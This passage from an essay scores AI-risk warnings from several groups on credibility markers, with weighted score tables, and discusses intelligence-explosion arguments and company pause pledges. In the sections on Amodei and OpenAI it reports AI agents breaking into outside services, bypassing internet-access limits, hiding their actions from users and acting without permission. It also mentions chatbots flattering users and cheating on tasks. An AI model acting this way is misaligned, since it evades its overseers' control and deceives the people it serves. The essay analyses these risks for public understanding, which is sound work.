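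| No date-setting | A range in the report and a year in the headline | Probabilities for several dates, the same in the report and in interviews |
| Updating on evidence | Small public concessions on side issues | A statement in advance of which result would change the estimate, and by how much |
| Willingness to bet | A token bet | A stake that would hurt to lose, with an outside judge |
| Independent expert endorsement | A long list of signatures | A random sample of relevant specialists, with the response rate |
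| Separation of belief from group identity | A neutral name and a few friendly critics | Critics whom the group neither chose nor pays, and members who dissented and stayed |

Guessed inputs cause the largest errors when a model multiplies them. Suppose a model multiplies three guesses to get a 1% risk of disaster, and each guess could be three times too high or too low. The risk could then be anywhere from about 0.04% to 27%, even if the model reports it as 1.00%.

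Measurements can sometimes replace the guesses. Landau-Taylor gives the example of nuclear winter, the prediction that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. By his account, smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as the models predicted, and smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. Oil wells and forests burn differently from cities, so these fires are only a partial test.

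Camping's billboards are a good example of predictions that nearly any outcome would satisfy. Grüneisen reports in *Rapture Me Not* that the evidence for his date included natural disasters, war and economic crises, and almost any year has all three. A subtler trick is to make many risky predictions and advertise only the ones that come true. Someone who makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck, has an 88% chance of at least one success. This is why a forecaster's list of predictions has to be complete. Forecasters can still pad a complete list with easy predictions, so each one also needs a probability from somebody who disagrees with them.

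A group can gain more than it loses by making bets and concessions. A campaign group that bets $1,000 in public and receives $20,000 in donations from the news coverage is $19,000 better off even if it loses the bet. A group that admits to several small mistakes each year gains a reputation for honesty and gives up nothing it cares about.

The harder checks also become less useful once groups know about them, but more slowly, because groups can't fully control the results. A mistaken group can easily learn to publish predictions with probabilities, but it can't make the predictions come true.

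### Numbers and footnotes in AI forecasts

Landau-Taylor accuses AI forecasters of something close to the first fake in the table. In his Palladium essay he says they feed "wild assumptions" into quantitative models, and that the results have no value for predicting the future. He thinks most readers are dazzled by a graph and few ask where its numbers came from. He also objects to AI Impacts' surveys, because guesses about superhuman AI are still guesses however many are collected. He cites in support Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who did point out that nobody can score such forecasts in time. But they also proposed a way to improve them, which suggests they did not think the forecasts worthless.

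He also complains that careful writers hedge their claims but are generally happy to lend their authority to popular versions in which journalists and activists have dropped the hedges. The public hears that the end is near, and when the disaster fails to arrive, the careful writers can point out that they never said it would.

The AI Futures Project has a good answer to the charge that its mathematics is only for show. It publishes its assumptions so that readers can change them, and mathematics meant only to impress works best when nobody can examine it. The project has also admitted lapses, such as the error in its public graph and Lifland's early look at the simple model's output. A group that only wanted to look rigorous would have had little reason to reveal them.

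Publishing a model's code lets outsiders find mistakes in the calculation, but it doesn't make the model's guesses any better supported. Few readers will rerun the model, so most still have to trust the people who do. Outsiders can also change the inputs without learning whether the model has the right structure.

Landau-Taylor describes the *AI 2027* team as "quick" to clarify what the year in the title meant, but it did so more than seven months after publication. The team did not invent the caveat to escape criticism, because a footnote in the original already contained it.

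Readers can test for a movable caveat by looking at which misreadings a group corrects. A group that corrects only the errors that embarrass it is using its caveats to protect itself. In January 2026 the team objected to newspapers that had made its forecast look like a retreat. If it objected as promptly to admirers who treated 2027 as a fixed date, that would be good evidence that it wanted people to understand the forecast.

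### Copying and learning

Some groups adopt a marker because they want to be believed and others because they want to avoid mistakes, so its spread is not always bad. In the example of 1,000 warnings, 380 more false warners adopt the marker when the share of them showing it rises from 20% to 60%. If all 380 only copy its appearance, a marked warning has a 6.6% chance of being true. If they all adopt the practice sincerely, and it leads half of them to discover their error and withdraw, the chance is 9.5% and 190 fewer false warnings circulate.

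An outsider can rarely tell which motive a group has, and many groups probably have both. The Discovery Institute may have meant what it wrote about solid research, but before the research was done, its plan already included a phase of "cultural confrontation". Robinson may have sincerely believed that his signers were qualified. A reader can instead ask whether the practice has ever led the group to publish something unwelcome. For example, when the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario for 2025, it preferred the averaging method that made its forecasts look worse.

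## Scoring AI risk claims by who makes them

AI risk as a whole cannot have a score, because the people who warn about AI make different claims and support them in different ways. Five claimants cover most of the range:

| Claimant | What they claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | Somebody builds it with anything like present methods |
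| AI Futures Project | AI will probably be able to do AI research without humans during 2027, and might then escape control | Nobody deliberately slows development much |
| International AI Safety Report | Current systems cannot cause a lasting loss of control, and experts disagree about later ones | AI's abilities, its behaviour and its deployment would all have to go wrong |
| Joint statements of 2026 | Automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's control | Shortages of computing power and other obstacles don't prevent it |
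| AI companies | More capable agents that behave as badly as some already have could cause catastrophic damage | Safety work falls behind |

A reader who thinks superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares but can still accept the other four claims.

The charge that AI risk is theology applies to only one row of the table. The founders of Mechanize make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They call a theory theological when it concerns all-powerful beings that don't exist, rests on long abstract reasoning and parables, and ends in a choice between salvation and extinction. They say a theory can be wrong without being theological, as with belief in a flat Earth, which starts from observation. In the same essay, they call flattery by chatbots and cheating on tasks plausible future risks because today's systems already do both.

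### What 1,224 employees signed

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes in full. The signatories write that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", they write, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

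The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They give no date or probability and never mention extinction. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

People with very different beliefs could sign it, as with the 2023 extinction statement. Dean Ball of OpenAI says he does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary. Another OpenAI signatory does not favour stopping, while a third, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Soares complains that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of recent break-ins while signatories think of AI replacing humanity. Zvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate, but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. The signatures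 therefore support only the weakest reading.

By an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The employee totals came from LinkedIn and covered whole companies, so the share among AI researchers is probably higher. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day, so most signatories were publicly agreeing with their employer.

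### What the September paper claims

Two months later, 22 researchers published a paper with a much fuller argument. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Those who work at companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research, like a larger and faster workforce, and produce better systems that enlarge the workforce further. They estimate that once AI can do expert research at today's running costs, one company's computers could support the equivalent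 of millions of top researchers.

They then list four things that could stop the loop:

- Each further advance may take more research than the last.
- Experiments need computing power and data, and both may run short.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some steps, such as training runs that last three months, take time however many researchers there are.

Most research on the first obstacle estimates a number called r, which measures how much progress extra research effort produces. Even after full automation, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same speed if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Past data on three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other obstacle appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

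Chan and colleagues also report evidence against their own conclusion. The limited data suggest that this kind of explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

Chan and colleagues mention extinction only as a possible result of losing control, which they write could "potentially" lead to a range of catastrophes, including, "at the extreme", the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They give no probability. The headline of a Korean newspaper report by 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, translates roughly as "an intelligence explosion would mean the end of humanity", although the article keeps the qualification about extreme cases.

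### What Amodei claims

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the most detailed of the company warnings. In January 2026 he criticised AI "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though he also thought real danger was much closer than in 2023. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

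He argues that more capable agents with the same bad behaviour could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months or how likely he thinks this is. He says only that agents "could" be capable of it, so a year without such an attack would not show that he was wrong. Researchers could still check the claim by testing new agents on an isolated copy of a large network.

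His proposals have three parts:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that pacing AI development does not mean halting it. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says the right choices can make the risks "very small".

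The AI Futures Project wants much more than Amodei does. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. The project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Like Carlsmith and Soares, Amodei and the project both fear a loss of control but disagree about how hard it is to prevent.

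### Thresholds are promises with conditions

AI companies also publish thresholds, which state what a company promises to do if its AI reaches a certain level of ability. A reader can check whether the AI has reached that level, whether the company then kept its promise, and whether it rewrote the promise first.

Anthropic had pledged to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that version of its safety policy, and under the new one it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could therefore keep developing AI without adequate safeguards if its competitors were close behind, so the public has lost most of the protection the pledge offered.

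There is a serious argument for the change, which is that the danger may grow if one careful company stops and careless ones continue. The people who signed the July letter describe the same pressure. But the old pledge had value because it would have bound Anthropic even when keeping it hurt the company, and the new version does not bind it then.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is better on action and weaker on rules that outsiders can check. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks, the top level in its published framework. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, limiting its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Later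 that month, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

최, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's safety standard. The model reportedly hid its actions from users, carried on without permission and got into outside services.

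These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and presumably cost it money. They also show that a company can stop work when something goes wrong, which weakens the claim that competition rules out any pause. But OpenAI itself decided when each pause began and ended. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check such decisions, and Sam Altman has promised to admit them.

Amodei proposes a law that would forbid companies to use a much more capable new model to build better ones during the model's first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's latest commitments are smaller. It is trying a 14-day version and has delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's team estimated the effects of both with its forecasting model. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the speed-up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would hold back dangerous abilities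 by only two or three days, though the team thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei also says that Anthropic "would stop" if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is the company's most important promise, and the hardest to check because he does not say what evidence would convince him of this.

### Commercial motives in both directions

Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A warning that AI could soon take over the internet is also a claim to investors that AI is extremely powerful. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of Amodei's essay, though he takes Amodei at his word.

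A coordinated slowdown might also benefit the leading companies, because others could find it harder to catch up. Amodei himself writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

AI companies also have a motive to understate risk, which gets less attention. A company that believed nobody could make advanced AI safe would have no defensible business. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says Amodei "has to take" the position that good practice can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. So Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate how powerful AI will be and to understate how hard it is to control. Warnings can also hurt a company by inviting restrictions. Fortune reports that before the July letter, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had led OpenAI to delay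 the full release of GPT-5.6.

A reader can deal with mixed motives by splitting a company's statement into parts and asking which parts go against the company's interests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would cancel a major model's release 40% of the time if the model had a serious safety problem and 2% of the time if it didn't. The cancellation then has a likelihood ratio of 20, far more than the 1.5 in the earlier example of a company head's signature. It is strong evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had a serious problem, but much weaker evidence that later models will escape control, because the cancellation would also be expected if companies catch such problems in time.

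### The marks

These are the grades for the claims themselves:

| Claimant | Causal mechanism | Testable predictions | No date-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Partly met: clear steps, but the main one rests on an analogy | Cannot be tested: concerns a machine nobody has built | Partly met: no date, but no odds either |
| AI Futures Project | Partly met: a published model up to automated research, then a story | Met: dated forecasts with published misses | Met: probabilities spread over years |
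| International AI Safety Report | Met: separate evidence on abilities, behaviour and deployment | Partly met: a checkable claim about current systems, but no forecast | Met: no date, and no demand that depends on one |
| Joint statements | Met: a feedback loop and four things that could stop it | Partly met: conditions that would stop the loop, but no odds of disaster | Met: "the next few years", with reasons for doubt |
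| AI companies | Partly met: few steps between a real break-in and a far larger one | Partly met: a botnet in 6 to 12 months, but only as something that could happen | Partly met: a range with no explanation |

The other four markers describe the people who make the claims:

| Claimant | Updating on evidence | Willingness to bet | Independent experts | Separate from group identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
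| Yudkowsky and Soares | Partly met: admitted surprises without saying how much each should count | Partly met: Yudkowsky's $100 bet | Not met: most experts' estimates are far lower | Not met: the best-known defenders all work at MIRI |
| AI Futures Project | Met: dates moved both ways, with reasons | Partly met: reputations, but no money | Partly met: METR's figures support the speed, but many experts expect later dates | Partly met: open disagreement, but the same few people choose the inputs |
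| International AI Safety Report | Partly met: a new edition each year, but no figures to compare | Not met: nobody staked anything on it | Met: more than 100 experts, including sceptics | Met: sceptics and government advisers took part |
| Joint statements | Cannot be tested: two texts, two months apart | Not met: signing cost little | Met: academics as well as people who build these systems | Partly met: rival companies and universities, but people who chose to sign |
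| AI companies | Met: Amodei named the events that changed his mind | Partly met: costly pauses, but a weakened pledge | Partly met: rival company heads agreed, with similar interests | Partly met: some staff who left kept the belief, but Anthropic recruits people on it |

Mechanize gives a better reason than most for doubting the analogy between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every part of the network that produces the behaviour. If training resembles human learning more than evolution, developers should find an AI's goals easier to predict than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The analogy might still hold for systems far more capable than today's, so a grade of "partly met" seems fairer than "not met".

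The AI Futures Project's grade for expert endorsement combines very different opinions. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. He made these predictions after METR's investigation of Anthropic, which also changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so his forecasts and the project's are not independent. The psychologist Gary Marcus, by contrast, called the *AI 2027* scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. The same article quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who rejects the timeline but takes the danger seriously.

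### Changing the weights

The scoring works the same way as it did for past warnings. Doubling a marker's weight doubles both the points a claimant earns on it and the points available.

| Claimant | Equal weights | Predictions count double | Experts count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| International AI Safety Report | 10 of 14 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
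| Joint statements | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| AI companies | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The companies rank fourth and Yudkowsky and Soares rank last under all three weightings, but the order of the top three changes. With equal weights, the AI Futures Project and the safety report tie for first, and the joint statements come third. If predictions count double, the AI Futures Project comes first, the safety report second and the joint statements third. If experts count double, the safety report comes first, the joint statements second and the AI Futures Project third.

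A reader could move Yudkowsky and Soares off the bottom, above the joint statements, by changing one weight so that betting counts more than five times as much as any other marker. That would be a strange choice, because Camping's followers met the betting marker.

The gaps among the top three are too small to matter. Ehrlich's famine warning scored 64% and was badly wrong. The safety report scores well partly because it claims so little. It takes much less evidence to show that experts disagree about loss of control than to support a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027. A high score therefore means that a claimant has supported their own claim well. Readers still have to compare the claims to judge how large the danger is.

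### Where fair assessors would differ

One assessor could decide that the International AI Safety Report describes the present and makes no predictions, which would lower its grade for predictions to "not met" and its total to 64%, just below the joint statements. Another might accept the AI Futures Project's takeover story as a full mechanism, because it sets out the steps in order and anyone can dispute them. That would raise the project's total to 79% and leave it clearly first.

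The joint statements' score depends on how an assessor treats the missing grade for updating. Hinton and Bengio have each documented a change of mind, which might justify "partly met" and a total of 64%. An assessor who gives no points for anything untestable would score the statements at 57%, the same as the companies.

People would disagree most about the companies' scores. Someone who thinks a safety pledge is worthless if the company can rewrite it would grade them "not met" on betting. They might also lower the updating grade to "partly met", because Anthropic loosened its pledge for competitive reasons in the same year that Amodei became more worried. The companies would then score 43%.

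A sympathetic assessor could also raise the score for Yudkowsky and Soares. Harms says they do give simple arguments, which might earn "met" for mechanism. Their claims about weaker systems could earn "partly met" for predictions, and the grade for group identity might rise to "partly met" because Yampolskiy and other outsiders share their near-certainty. Their total would then be 7 of 14, or 50%, which would put them above the companies if the same assessor had also lowered the companies' scores. Expert endorsement would stay "not met" under any reasonable grading of the present evidence, because so few experts outside their circle think extinction is nearly certain.
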